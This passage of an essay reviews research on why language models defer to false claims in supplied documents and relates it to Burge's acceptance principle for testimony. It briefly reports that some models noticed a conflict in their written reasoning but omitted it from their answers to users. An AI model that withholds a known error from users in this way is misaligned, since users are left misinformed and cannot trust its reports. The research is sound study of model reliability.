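Many of the questions were obscure. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of them correctly and Claude 52%, so the models often didn't know the correct answer. But ignorance cannot explain the whole result. In another condition, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude did so on 93.2%.

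The test is also odd because the false sentence had no source and came in the user's own message, directly before the question. A person who read "The director of this film is David Nutter. Who directed it?" might answer "David Nutter" too, assuming that the questioner wanted to hear it back.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test. It used 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong answer. When given the article, the models chose the wrong answer in most cases, and only about a third of their responses pointed out the conflict. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge more often than the others.

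Luo and colleagues also placed false documents in everyday requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged the least plausible false claims almost every time but the most plausible ones only about 25% of the time. They were not consistently more careful when the stakes were higher. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim, while Sonnet 5 more often refused.

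These models already knew the answers, so training on gold passages should have done the least to make them trust documents. They rejected absurd claims, as expected, but not plausible ones. Either the effect that Goyal and colleagues found is weaker in recent models, or something else is offsetting it.

### Does pretraining teach trust?

Most documents are internally consistent, and a model could learn to trust text from that alone. If a biography gives a date of birth in its first line and repeats it later, a model can predict the later date by copying the earlier one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, tested this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. When each document described a person only once, the models learned to recall facts but could not use a supplied text. When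 each document described a person twice in different words, the models learned both skills. If a supplied text then contradicted what they had learned, they consistently followed the text, even on facts they knew very well.

This changed when the researchers altered 1% of the details in the opening descriptions and left the later ones correct. As training went on, the models came to prefer their stored knowledge.

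The earlier arithmetic of true and false passages shows why 1% can be enough. If the text is right 99% of the time, a model that remembers more than 99% of the facts does better to trust its memory when the two conflict, but it would never do better that way if the text had no errors.

The errors also made the models worse at reading about people who weren't in their training data, with accuracy as low as 31.5%. Accuracy rose to 84.0% when Kim and colleagues made a few people appear very often in the data and most appear rarely, as in real text. The models then relied on memory for the people who appeared often and on the text for the rest.

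Real pretraining data contains both errors and rare subjects, so one would expect it to produce a similar balance. Kim and colleagues followed Pythia 6.9B through pretraining and found that it tended to answer from the supplied text early on, but later from stored knowledge. By the end, it gave the stored answer in 86.8% of conflicts and the text's answer in 5.3%. For Olmo 7B, another open model, the figures were 55.1% and 38.9%.

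Instruction tuning on TULU reversed this. Afterwards, Pythia gave the text's answer 77.7% of the time and Olmo 71.6%. These two models learned to use a text during pretraining, but most of their tendency to favor it over a known fact came from instruction tuning. Goyal and colleagues saw a much smaller net gain when they tuned Llama 2 7B on TULU, from about 30% to 35%. The two groups used different tests, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make relying on either figure risky.

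Kim and colleagues also varied the amount of error in their small models' tuning data. A model whose pretraining text contained 1% errors relied more on supplied text after brief tuning on error-free data. A model with error-free pretraining began to rely on its memory after tuning on data with errors, especially where it was confident, and more errors made the effect stronger. This is close to a direct test of the claim that always-correct passages produce credulity, and the results support it. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could add errors to the tuning data when a model will search the open web and leave them out when it will read a carefully checked legal or medical database.

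### Is the model just doing what it is asked?

A model trained to follow instructions may treat a document placed beside a question as a request to answer from that document. The results for commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment fit this explanation well. When shown the same kind of false sentence, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time by default and 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. A model that believed the sentence would not abandon it so easily. Under the working definition of belief as a stable disposition, most of these answers were acceptances without belief.

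DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick responded much less to the instruction. Jeripity Venkata suggests that whatever tuning makes the commercial models defer by default also makes them better at resisting when told to, in which case some of their apparent credulity is obedience. GPT-5.2 fits this explanation less well, since plausible passages often swayed it even when it was told to use its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues gave it whole passages instead of single sentences, which may explain some of the difference.

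Obedience also cannot explain why models so often fail to mention an error. No instruction forbids a model from adding, "This article contradicts the usual view", and a user drafting a health leaflet would want to know. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their written reasoning than in their answers to users, so the models sometimes detected the conflict but left it out of the answer.

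### Faithfulness as a goal

Many researchers want models to follow the supplied text, which they call *faithfulness*, because a model that departs from its sources may invent things or repeat outdated facts. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 4,900 problems. In about a thousand of them, the passage contradicts common knowledge. For example, one passage presents wood as magnetic, and the question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The model's answer is marked correct if it says that wood is magnetic, as the passage does, and wrong if it says that wood is buoyant.

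The prompt limits the model to the information in the passage, so "magnetic" is a fair answer that reports the passage without endorsing it. Other parts of the test reward caution, where the correct answer is "unknown" if the passage lacks the answer and "conflict" if two documents contradict each other. But training a model to score higher on the thousand false passages would reward it for giving false answers, and the model might keep doing so on questions that lack the instruction.

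Training of this kind works in the laboratory, but it has side effects. Longpre and colleagues nearly eliminated a model's use of its stored answers by tuning it on passages with substituted names. When Goyal and colleagues added similar passages to Alpaca, amounting to 10% of its size, Llama 2 7B followed the altered biographies more often but did no better on the altered sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD dropped from 76% to 62%. The researchers think accuracy dropped because the added data had taught the model to avoid true answers, and the answers in SQuAD are true.

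It is much harder to say how far deliberate training of this kind explains the behaviour of commercial models. Wang and colleagues note that the tuning data for the official chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 is not public, even though the weights are. Some indirect evidence suggests that faithfulness training has not made models accept everything. Of the false passages that Luo and colleagues tried, models accepted those from FaithEval least often. A model trained simply to repeat whatever the passage contained would have accepted the claim that wood is magnetic as readily as a subtle error about psychology.

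### How far is "artifact" the right word?

If the credulity of present models were an unintended by-product of reading-comprehension data, removing the passages from the tuning data should remove most of it. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, models tuned without passages gave 16% to 28% fewer false answers than matching models tuned with them, which is a rough estimate of the share of credulity that comes from this training. The true share could be lower, for the reason already given about tuning without passages, or higher in a commercial model that has had much more training of this kind.

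The rest of the credulity probably has several causes that are hard to separate. Pretraining enables a model to copy from a text, instruction tuning teaches it to use what the user provides, and some developers reward it for staying close to its sources. Gold-context data can also enter at any of these stages, since instruction-tuning datasets often include reading exercises and faithfulness training consists largely of such exercises.

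The word "artifact" is therefore misleading for the general tendency to answer from a supplied document. Developers wanted that tendency, and a model without it would be useless for summarising a contract or reading last week's news. The word is more accurate for a model's failure to point out an error when it can answer a medical question correctly but copies the wrong answer from a well-written article into a leaflet. The people who wrote the reading exercises and designed the faithfulness tests didn't intend that failure, but their examples rewarded the passage's answer and gave no credit for adding that the passage was wrong.

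## What does Burge's acceptance principle say, and how is it defended?

Children believe what adults tell them long before they can check any of it. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held in 1764 that two natural tendencies prepare people for this. People are inclined to say what they really think, which he called the principle of veracity, and to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity.

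Reid defended natural credulity by describing life without it. In a passage Graham quotes, Reid supposes that people believed nobody without positive evidence that the speaker was telling the truth. Most of them would find no reason to believe even a thousandth of what they heard, and children would be impossible to teach. Reid added that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow along with them, but he thought it was strongest in childhood and that experience then limited it.

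These remarks explain why people trust each other, but a tendency could be useful and still produce beliefs that nobody has a right to hold. In *Content Preservation*, Burge (1993) defended the acceptance principle as a rule about when people have a right to believe what they are told, and looked for its basis in the nature of reason rather than in facts about human beings.

### Clause by clause

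Graham illustrates the principle with a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane, Washington, where the weather is nothing like Seattle's. Her listener has never heard of Spokane and has no evidence for or against her trustworthiness, but under the principle he is entitled to believe her.

*What Entitlement Is* (Majors, 2015) reproduces the 1993 wording of the principle, under which a person is "entitled to accept as true" whatever meets the principle's conditions. In this debate, accepting something means coming to believe it, so a listener who only humours the stranger has not accepted what she says.

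One condition is that someone has *presented* the statement *as true*. Asserting, reporting, certifying and agreeing count, but guessing and suggesting do not. Burge also leaves out what a speaker merely implies. Suppose someone asks a colleague whether she has finished a report, and she answers that she has been in meetings all day. The principle covers her claim about the meetings but not the hint that the report is unfinished. Graham would include such hints, because speakers make them openly and stand by them.

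The message must also be *intelligible* to the hearer. Burge's original wording seems to require that the hearer understand it correctly. Graham rewords the principle so that apparent understanding is enough, and he says Burge accepts the change. A traveller who mishears "4:15" as "4:50" can then be entitled to her false belief about the train, just as someone fooled by an optical illusion can be entitled to a false belief.

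Finally, there must be no *stronger reasons* against believing the message, meaning defeaters that outweigh the entitlement. If the listener clearly remembers a map that shows Spokane in another state, he should hesitate. Burge did not expect adults to accept messages by default alone very often. He wondered, admitting to some exaggeration, whether the default could ever settle what to believe for anyone over eleven. He meant the principle as a starting point for reasoning about whom to believe, and he thought it could serve as one even if people rarely relied on it alone.

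### A warrant without reasons

Burge uses *warrant* for anything that gives a person the right to hold a belief, as far as truth and knowledge are concerned. He divides warrants into justifications, which consist of reasons, and entitlements, which do not. A detective who infers from muddy boots that a suspect was in the garden has a justification. The man who believes the stranger about Spokane has an entitlement. He believes her without reasoning that she presented a claim as true, that he understood it, and that claims of this kind are acceptable.

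A hearer can be entitled to accept what they are told without being able to state the acceptance principle or even understand it. Burge points out that children, and often adults, have no reasons against what they hear and accept it instinctively. If they had to know the principle first, hardly anyone would have a warrant for anything learned from other people. Burge calls such demands hyper-intellectualized. Graham compares the norms behind an entitlement to standards of health. An animal can meet those standards without knowing what they are, whereas a cook has to follow a recipe knowingly.

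Albert Casullo objected in 2007 that the hearer's warrant must be a justification. The hearer has to understand what the speaker said and that she presented it as a claim. These states of understanding have propositions as their content, as reasons do, so Casullo concluded that the hearer's belief rests on reasons. Majors replies that a state can contribute to a warrant without being a reason. A belief typically rests on reasons when the believer has inferred it from them, and the man listening to the stranger did not infer his belief from anything.

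Burge's own definitions moved in this direction. In 1993 he described justifications as involving reasons to which the person has access. According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, he had dropped the access requirement by 2011, so that a warrant counted as a justification if it involved reasons at all.

### From an intelligible message to a true one

Burge thinks that reflection on ordinary practice is the best ground for adopting the principle. He also offers an argument to explain why it holds. Graham compares this to Kant's procedure in ethics. Kant took it for granted that some actions are right and others wrong, and then looked for the basis of morality in reason. Someone can agree with Kant that killing is wrong and reject his explanation, and in the same way a reader can keep the acceptance principle and reject Burge's argument for it. The argument has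 four steps:

1. An intelligible message that someone presents as true is, other things equal, a sign of a rational source.
2. One function of reason is to present truths, whatever the interests of the person reasoning.
3. So a rational source is, other things equal, a source of truth.
4. So a hearer is entitled to accept an intelligible message that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

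Step 1 depends on what it takes for a message to mean something. Burge argues that a claim about Spokane's weather has its content only because of a larger system of perceiving, believing and acting. Beliefs and intentions, in turn, must mostly conform to norms of reason. An apparent message can still be a fluke, as when waves leave marks on a beach that look like a word, and Burge allows for such cases by calling intelligibility a fallible sign. Graham notes that the step would apply equally to a Martian or an intelligent blob.

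A rational being also perceives, remembers, draws inferences and corrects its mistakes, so under normal conditions most of its beliefs should be true. Burge adds that a rational person would not make assertions about matters outside her competence. But a being could have true beliefs and keep them to itself, or say the opposite, so Step 2 is meant to connect what a rational speaker believes with what she tells others.

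"Other things equal" refers to normal conditions, which Graham takes to be roughly those in which people acquired the ability to understand one another. Burge requires a warrant to come from an ability that is reliable in those conditions, but the hearer need not be in them when she uses it. Someone who unknowingly moves to a town of habitual liars keeps her entitlement to believe the neighbours until she has some reason for suspicion. A hearer can therefore follow the principle faultlessly and still acquire mostly false beliefs. The principle makes no claim about how often people tell the truth, so evidence that lying is common would not refute it. Graham remarks that normal conditions may be rarer than one would think.

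### Memory in a long proof

Burge considers his argument for the principle *a priori*, meaning that its force comes from reason or understanding rather than the senses. People know a priori that 5 + 7 = 12, but they have to look to know that a car needs washing. For Burge, an a priori warrant can be fallible. A mathematician may have good grounds for a complicated proposition that turns out to be false. Observation can also undermine an a priori warrant, for instance if she learns that she had a high fever while working on the proposition.

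In 1993 Burge made the bolder claim that a person can sometimes know a particular fact a priori on someone else's word. His paper opens with Descartes, who held that long deductions from evident mathematical premises give demonstrative knowledge, even though they are more open to error than simple insights. Burge agreed that such knowledge is a priori but set aside Descartes's claim that it is certain.

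Long deductions depend on memory. If the last step of a forty-line proof uses line 3, the mathematician no longer has the support for line 3 in mind by then and has to remember that it holds. Burge argues that memory only keeps line 3 available, together with whatever warrant it already had. Memory has to work properly for the proof to succeed, but it adds nothing to the support for the theorem. On this view, the proof doesn't need an extra premise saying that she remembers establishing line 3 and that her memory is usually right. Her evidence for that premise would come from experience, so if it were part of the proof, no long proof could give a priori knowledge.

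Burge thought that one person could pass a priori knowledge to another by communicating it. Graham gives the example of Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is a prime number and tells Rick. Rick cannot prove it, but on Burge's 1993 view he now knows it a priori too, because his knowledge depends on hers. But if Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas, her knowledge is empirical, because Steve or someone before him had to look at the animals.

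The comparison with memory is incomplete, because a hearer also gains a warrant of his own, while someone who recalls an old belief gains no new warrant. If Sally had been sincere but wrong, Rick would still have been entitled to believe her, though his belief would not have been knowledge. *Is Memory Preservation?* accepts that a person may reason from what she seems to remember without adding premises about the quality of her memory, but disputes Burge's view that memory simply preserves content.

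### Hearing what someone said

Rick has to use his senses to hear Sally before he can believe her. Burge did not deny this, but argued that in some cases perception only triggers the hearer's understanding, and the warrant comes from the understanding alone. Similarly, a student may need a diagram to follow a geometrical proof, but her grasp of the proof supports her belief in the theorem, not her eyesight.

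Burge restricted the claim to sentences that a hearer can understand just by mastering the concepts, such as "2 is a prime number". His reply to David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith, *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (Burge, 1997), granted that understanding a speaker often involves seeing what she is pointing to. In those cases the warrant is partly empirical.

Anne Bezuidenhout argued in 1998 against Burge's comparison of communication with memory, which requires that communication simply preserve content. Speakers often mean much more than their sentences conventionally mean. Someone who declines a sandwich by saying "I've eaten" means that she has eaten recently, and her hearer works this out from the situation. If most sentences are like this, few or none fit Burge's description. Graham accepts that fewer cases may fit than Burge imagined, but Burge needed only some possible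 cases, and simple arithmetic is a good candidate.

Anna-Sara Malmgren objected in 2006 that a hearer knows that someone made a claim only by knowing that a particular person made it, which always takes observation. Graham replies that the hearer could learn these things separately. For example, the hearer could use his senses to learn that Phillip spoke, and his understanding to learn that someone asserted that cats are smaller than elephants.

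Burge also imagined beings whose assertions pass directly from one brain to another, without sounds or writing. He thought they could know through understanding alone that someone had asserted something, which suggested to him that perception might not be essential to humans' warrant either.

### What the postscript withdraws

By 2011 Burge had given up this part of his view because of his later work on perception. He explained the change in a postscript to the 1993 paper. He argued there that a warrant comes from using a reliable way of reaching the truth, and that the warrant is empirical if perception is part of it. Humans understand one another by telling sounds or marks apart and associating them with meanings, so their understanding is reliable only if their perception is.

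Graham recounts that Burge then reconsidered each of his comparisons. A student can misread a diagram and still find a sound proof, because the theorem does not depend on what the diagram showed, but someone who wants to know what a speaker asserted has to get the words right. Memory keeps a content the person already had, while a hearer must form a new representation of what another person has said. The beings who communicate without perception are still possible, but their possibility shows only that some other creature could have an a priori warrant.

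Burge therefore withdrew his claims that a human hearer can know a priori that someone has asserted something, can have an a priori warrant for believing it, and can come to know it a priori. He now holds that the warrant is always empirical, though he calls it "barely empirical" in the simplest cases. On this view, a pupil who believes Pythagoras's theorem on a teacher's word has empirical knowledge of it.

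Majors reports that the 1993 formulation of the acceptance principle stands and that Burge still thinks the principle itself is knowable a priori. His explanation of why hearers may believe speakers has hardly changed. The pupil needs to hear the teacher to learn what he said, but Burge still holds that her general right to believe what people say comes from the nature of reason.

### Rational liars

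This explanation has to connect a speaker's rationality to the truth of what she says, and lies are an obvious obstacle. According to *Conspiracies and Lyes*, this is a fundamental difference between testimony and both perception and memory, because it can be rational for a speaker not to say what she believes, whereas eyesight involves no motive to deceive.

Burge raised the difficulty himself in 1993. He accepted that a lie can serve the liar's interests and so be rational in one sense. But he held that reason also has what he called a transpersonal function, which is to present the truth regardless of anyone's special interests. A liar's practical reasoning works against this function, which Burge describes as a disunity among the functions of reason. So even if lying is the sensible thing to do overall, the liar is not fully rational. A hearer may therefore presume that a rational speaker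 is sincere, unless he has some sign that special interests are involved.

Burge gives three reasons to accept such a function. First, evidence for a belief does not depend on who is considering it or on what that person wants. Second, people who deceive themselves are irrational in an important way, even when they benefit from it. Third, a person is entitled to rely on her memory or on a deduction even when the conclusion is against her interests.

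Graham accepts all three but denies that they show what Burge needs. He imagines two scientists competing for a prize that depends on the result of an experiment. The evidence favours one of them, and both have the same reason to believe the result, whatever they hope for. In Graham's terms, this shows that reason has an *impersonal* function of presenting the truth to the person reasoning. A *transpersonal* function, in his stricter sense, would be to present the truth to other people. The losing scientist ought to believe the result, but the example gives her no reason of the same kind to announce it.

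Graham argues that asserting is an action and believing is not. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Owens. Someone who believes something against the evidence because it comforts her has failed to be fully rational, but someone can be fully rational in taking a nap instead of a walk because she would rather rest. A liar might be more like the person taking the nap. She has a practical reason to tell the truth but, on this occasion, a stronger one not to, and it is hard to see how her faculty of reason is malfunctioning.

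A defender of Burge could answer that assertions differ from ordinary actions like baking bread because they express beliefs, so the standards for belief might apply to them too. Graham considers this reply and finds it suggestive but insufficient, since an action that expresses a belief is still an action. His criticism seems right, because Burge's three considerations all concern what a person should believe, not what she should say. The hearer's presumption of sincerity does not help either, because it assumes that lying is a lapse of reason, which is the point in dispute. Burge conceded in a footnote that the transpersonal function is not self-evident and that people have coherently questioned it.

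The objection leaves the acceptance principle intact. Graham believes that speakers are reliably sincere in normal conditions and that hearers are entitled to believe them. He thinks this sincerity may be a contingent fact about human social life, and he has defended something close to the principle on empirical grounds. The difference matters when hearers deal with unfamiliar sources. If sincerity depends on how people live together rather than following from reason, hearers can presume it only of speakers who live in a similar way, not of every rational speaker.

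### Honest mistakes

Even a transpersonal function would not guarantee true statements, because something can have a function and usually fail to perform it. Graham mentions the mechanism that makes rabbits run from danger, which may give false alarms more often than not and still keep enough rabbits alive. A sperm cell has the function of fertilizing an egg, but hardly any succeed. So if reason has the function of telling others the truth, it may do so often enough to be useful without doing so most of the time.

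Burge might reply that the abilities by which people represent the world are different from camouflage or sperm. In the 1990s he held that perception, one of these abilities, must be reliable in normal conditions. But he had rejected this view by 2003, which creates a further problem for his argument. Much of what people tell each other comes at least partly from what they have seen or heard. Honest communication, like memory, preserves false beliefs as faithfully as true ones, so testimony based on perception can be no more reliable than the perception itself. If reason alone cannot show that perception is reliable, it cannot show that testimony about the visible world is reliable either.

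Burge begins an answer in the postscript. He still holds that reasoning is necessarily reliable, and rational beings can use it to correct what they perceive. He calls it a "complex and deep issue" whether this is enough to make their perceptual beliefs necessarily reliable. So by his own account, he had not completed the a priori argument for the principle.

### Appeals to authority

*The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony (2006)* objects instead that Burge's view cannot distinguish legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. Suppose a cardiologist and a famous footballer each tell a patient that a certain pill is good for the heart. Both have presented something intelligible as true, so the principle appears to permit the patient to believe it on the footballer's authority, which is a textbook fallacy.

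Burge's final clause covers the ordinary version of this case. The patient knows that footballers do not usually study medicine, which is a strong reason not to take the footballer's word about the heart. The principle also doesn't require her to give the two claims equal weight. Burge allows that evidence of a speaker's competence adds to the hearer's warrant, so what the patient knows about cardiologists gives her more reason to believe a cardiologist than the default alone would.

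The objection is harder to answer if the patient has no idea who either speaker is. Graham explains that the entitlement is the same for every speaker and holds even when the hearer cannot tell who is talking. Knowing who is speaking matters mainly because it can supply defeaters or additional support. The patient would therefore start with the same entitlement to believe the footballer as to believe the cardiologist. Burge can defend this result, since the patient has done nothing wrong in believing a stranger she had no reason to doubt. But under the principle, hearers must use their other knowledge to tell experts from impostors, and a hearer who knows very little about speakers will seldom find a reason to withhold belief.

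## Do documents given to a model meet the principle's conditions?

Burge wrote about people telling each other things, but a document can reach a model without anyone telling the model anything. Five examples show how much documents differ in this respect. A user pastes in the lease on a flat and asks for a summary. A search tool returns a news page reporting that a car factory closed yesterday. A code interpreter adds up a column of expenses and returns 4,310. Another user asks for comments on a short story in which the mayor of Paris keeps a tiger. A researcher gives the model the altered passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan.

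### Who presents the document as true?

The acceptance principle covers only what someone presents as true. The reporter who wrote that the factory had closed presented this as true, and so did the news organisation that published it. The search tool selects pages for their relevance to a query, which does not amount to presenting their contents as true.

A person who supplies a document can also vouch for its contents. A user who pastes in a spreadsheet and writes, "I've checked these figures", asserts that they are right even if a colleague compiled them.

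Most of the lease sets terms rather than making claims. "The tenant shall pay £900 on the first of each month" imposes a duty and does not report that anyone has paid. A lease usually also contains some statements of fact, such as that the landlord owns the flat, which the parties present as true. To write a summary, the model only has to report what the lease contains. If the user then asks, "How much do I owe in June?", a plain answer also depends on this being the lease in force, which the user presented as true by calling it her lease.

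The instruction that comes with a document, such as "Answer from the passage below", is a command, so it doesn't state that the passage is true. A teacher can set comprehension questions on a passage full of errors without lying to the class. The instruction limits what the answer may draw on, and it could just as sensibly appear above the news page, the short story or the passage about Taiwan.

In everyday use, though, such a command may hint that the text is reliable. An employee who writes, "What is our refund policy? Answer from the handbook below", evidently thinks the handbook is correct. Burge's version of the principle would not cover this hint, but Graham's probably would. A researcher who puts the same command above the altered passage is not suggesting that the passage is reliable, yet the two inputs can look exactly alike to the model.

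Nobody presents it as true that the United States fought Taiwan. The original writer put "Germany", and the researchers who replaced it with "Taiwan" knew that the new sentence was false. The principle therefore doesn't apply under Burge's 1993 wording. It might apply under Graham's rewording, which requires only apparent understanding, because Graham counts mistaking another kind of utterance for an assertion as a way of misunderstanding a speaker. A reader who had no sign of the alteration and knew nothing about the war would be in the same position as the traveller who misheard the time of her train.

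### Telling claims from suppositions

Burge thinks hearers recognise an assertion mainly by its grammar. Graham explains that, on this view, the default marker of assertion is the declarative mood (the ordinary form of a statement rather than a question or command), which other signs can override. Burge uses *comprehension* for grasping what the words convey by themselves and *interpretation* for working out the rest from context.

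"The mayor of Paris keeps a tiger" has the same grammar in a short story as in a newspaper. To tell which one it comes from, the reader has to notice the title, the style or the user's request for comments on the plot. Context also matters within a news page. If the page reports that something closed "yesterday", the reader needs the page's date to know when. If the search tool returns an extract without that date, the model may seem to understand the sentence and still place the closure in the wrong week or year.

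Sometimes a sentence itself shows that its content is only a supposition. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested whether models detect this. They took 50 simple questions and replaced the real people and things with invented ones. One text read "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights", and the question was what they fought for. No model could have stored knowledge of the Zogloxians, so a correct answer had to come from the text. All the models answered almost perfectly.

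The researchers then rewrote each text so that it no longer answered the question. In different versions, the Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights, were unlikely to have done so, or might have done so. Two more versions used conditionals, for example that the Zogloxians would have fought for these rights if their society had been progressive. The researchers instructed the models to reply "None" when the text did not contain the answer. Most models handled plain denials well, but their scores fell sharply when the text contained "might have" or "if". The researchers examined ChatGPT's errors by hand and found that in about 95% of them it had ignored the qualification and answered "women's rights" as if the text had asserted it.

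Stored knowledge affected the results when the texts were about real things. If a text said that something might be true and the model already believed it, the model was more likely to give it as the answer. If the possibility contradicted what the model believed, most models declined to answer more often, which was correct. Basmov and colleagues describe these models as often right for the wrong reasons, since they seemed to decline more because of the contradiction than because of the word "may". GPT-4 (with one of two prompts), Llama 2 and Mixtral had followed plain false statements almost perfectly, but their stored knowledge interfered when the statements were hypothetical.

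The models were two versions of GPT-3.5, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. All date from 2023, so the error rates are no guide to current models. The questions may also have encouraged the mistake, because "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" presupposes that they fought for something. Most of the models did better when the researchers added a second step that asked whether the text contained evidence for the answer. This suggests that the models could sometimes recognise a supposition but did not check for one unless prompted.

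A model that reads "might have fought" as "fought" accepts something that nobody has claimed. Graham's allowance for apparent understanding would not help it much, because in Burge's framework an entitlement also requires the hearer's abilities to be working normally. Overlooking "might" is a failure of comprehension, unlike being fooled by a passage that looks genuine.

### Clocks, calculators and proofs

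Because the answer 4,310 came from a code interpreter, we need to ask whether a machine can be the kind of source Burge had in mind. His argument for the principle treats an intelligible message as a sign of a rational source. In 1997 Burge denied that this argument covers clocks. People rely on clocks, but a clock does not assert that it is noon, so their right to believe that it is noon must come from somewhere else.

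The next year, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, Burge took a different view of a computer used in mathematics. Duede and Davey (2024) explain and defend his position in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. The example is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them. The calculation took the computer over a month and was too long for anyone to go through by hand.

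Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that belief in the four-color theorem depended on an extra premise, that carefully written programs reliably produce true results. Only experience could support this premise, so he concluded that the theorem was known empirically. Burge replied that the mathematicians needed no such premise, just as someone following a long proof needs no premise about the quality of her memory. He regarded both memory and the computer as resources for reasoning, which a person may trust unless there is reason not to. The mathematicians were therefore entitled to accept what he called "intelligible presentations-as-true" in the print-outs, though they would have lost this entitlement if they had learned that the machine was faulty.

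Burge considered this entitlement a priori. He later decided that a hearer's warrant always depends partly on perception, so he would presumably now say the same about someone reading a print-out. The reader could still be entitled to accept the result by default.

Duede and Davey stress that this computer did what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, only faster. The two men knew the procedure and could in principle say which case the machine was checking and how. Burge contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of success would give other people inductive grounds for believing the genius, but not the entitlement that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey compare neural networks, including language models, to the genius, because usually nobody can say what procedure a trained network is following. They add that a program that checks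 proofs by known rules can make up for this. If the checker approves a proof that a language model wrote, mathematicians can know the theorem even if they understand neither the model's workings nor the proof.

This reasoning would entitle a person to accept the total of 4,310, because addition is a known procedure that anyone could carry out by hand. It would not show that the expenses were genuine, and it would not cover a tool that reports the temperature in Oslo. Duede and Davey use a thermometer as their example of an instrument that takes its user beyond mere reasoning, so trust in it needs empirical support. A database differs from both, since it returns whatever someone entered.

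A single fact can come from several of these sources. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a test for lead that involves an instrument reading, a calibration log, a database entry and a clinician's statement. Perhaps only the clinician asserts that the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. The reading could still deserve more trust than many assertions, because standards and logs can expose its errors. An output that nobody asserts can therefore be reliable, but the acceptance principle doesn't entitle us to accept it. Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, argue that trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory.

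Courts also have trouble classifying machines. The law tests human assertions with tools such as the hearsay rule and attacks on a witness's credibility. According to Roth, in *Machine Testimony*, courts sometimes treat what a machine conveys as hearsay, sometimes as physical evidence and sometimes as a method behind a human expert's opinion. Roth considers the results incoherent and thinks they leave juries poorly equipped to judge whether a machine is credible.

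### Text written by a language model

A language model might have written the news page about the factory. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present models cannot make assertions, even when they produce true and useful sentences. The argument starts from the claim that a speaker who successfully tells someone something cooperates with the listener. This cooperation requires what Almotahari calls *discursive respect*, a disposition to take proper account of the listener's aim in the conversation and act accordingly.

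In a joint activity, people owe this kind of respect to anyone who shows it to them, and someone who benefits from it without returning it is free riding. Almotahari argues that language models do not have this respect for people, because if they did, people would owe it to them in return, and nobody does. Because cooperation requires this respect and assertion requires the ability to cooperate, Almotahari concludes that models cannot assert. A model might still pass on knowledge in the way a reliable clock does. Almotahari borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells people things, and an indicator, such as a clock, which people can learn things from.

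Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller had defended the opposite view in 2020 with the example of an airport loudspeaker. They asked why an announcement is an assertion when an employee reads it out but not when a computer produces the same words for the same purpose. Almotahari answers that if the computer's announcement works without cooperation, it conveys knowledge in a fundamentally different way from human speech.

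The argument seems weakest in the step from what people owe a model to what the model is disposed to do. A model can adapt its answer to what a user is trying to find out whether or not anyone owes the model anything. Almotahari could reply that respect involves deliberation, and that a model only appears to deliberate. But then the conclusion would depend on whether models really think and decide, and the appeal to respect was supposed to avoid that dispute. Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a deliberately narrow sense, while Burge's "presenting as true" covers a wide range of statements, so a model might present something as true without asserting it in Almotahari's sense.

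A simpler solution to the airport example is that the airport is responsible for the announcement, whether an employee or a computer produces the sound. Similarly, a newspaper that publishes a machine-written report under its own name presents the report as true, and readers can hold it to account. But when a website generates thousands of pages that nobody reads before publication, no person or organisation has considered the claims on them. The pages are intelligible because the model learned to write from human authors, not by chance, as marks left by waves on a beach might be. However, their intelligibility indicates only that rational people once wrote similar sentences, and those people may have known nothing about the factory a page describes.

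A reader who can't tell the two websites apart might be entitled to believe either, at least on Graham's version of the principle, but she could acquire knowledge only from the first. Burge holds that what a hearer knows through testimony depends on the warrants of the people further back in the chain. If a model made up the report of the closure and the factory happened to close that day, the reader would have a true belief but would not know that the factory had closed.

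### Can a language model be entitled to anything?

On Burge's account, a reader does not need much sophistication to be entitled to believe something. In *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's collected papers on the subject, Begby stresses that young children and animals can have entitlements without having concepts such as evidence or reason. A model's inability to justify its trust in a document would therefore not prevent it from being entitled to believe the document.

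Learning from what others say is more demanding than seeing or remembering. Begby reports that Burge studies it because he suspects it is at least partly distinctive of persons and, on earth, of human beings. The words "on earth" allow for other kinds of person, but to learn this way a language model would have to be a person, or at least share the relevant abilities.

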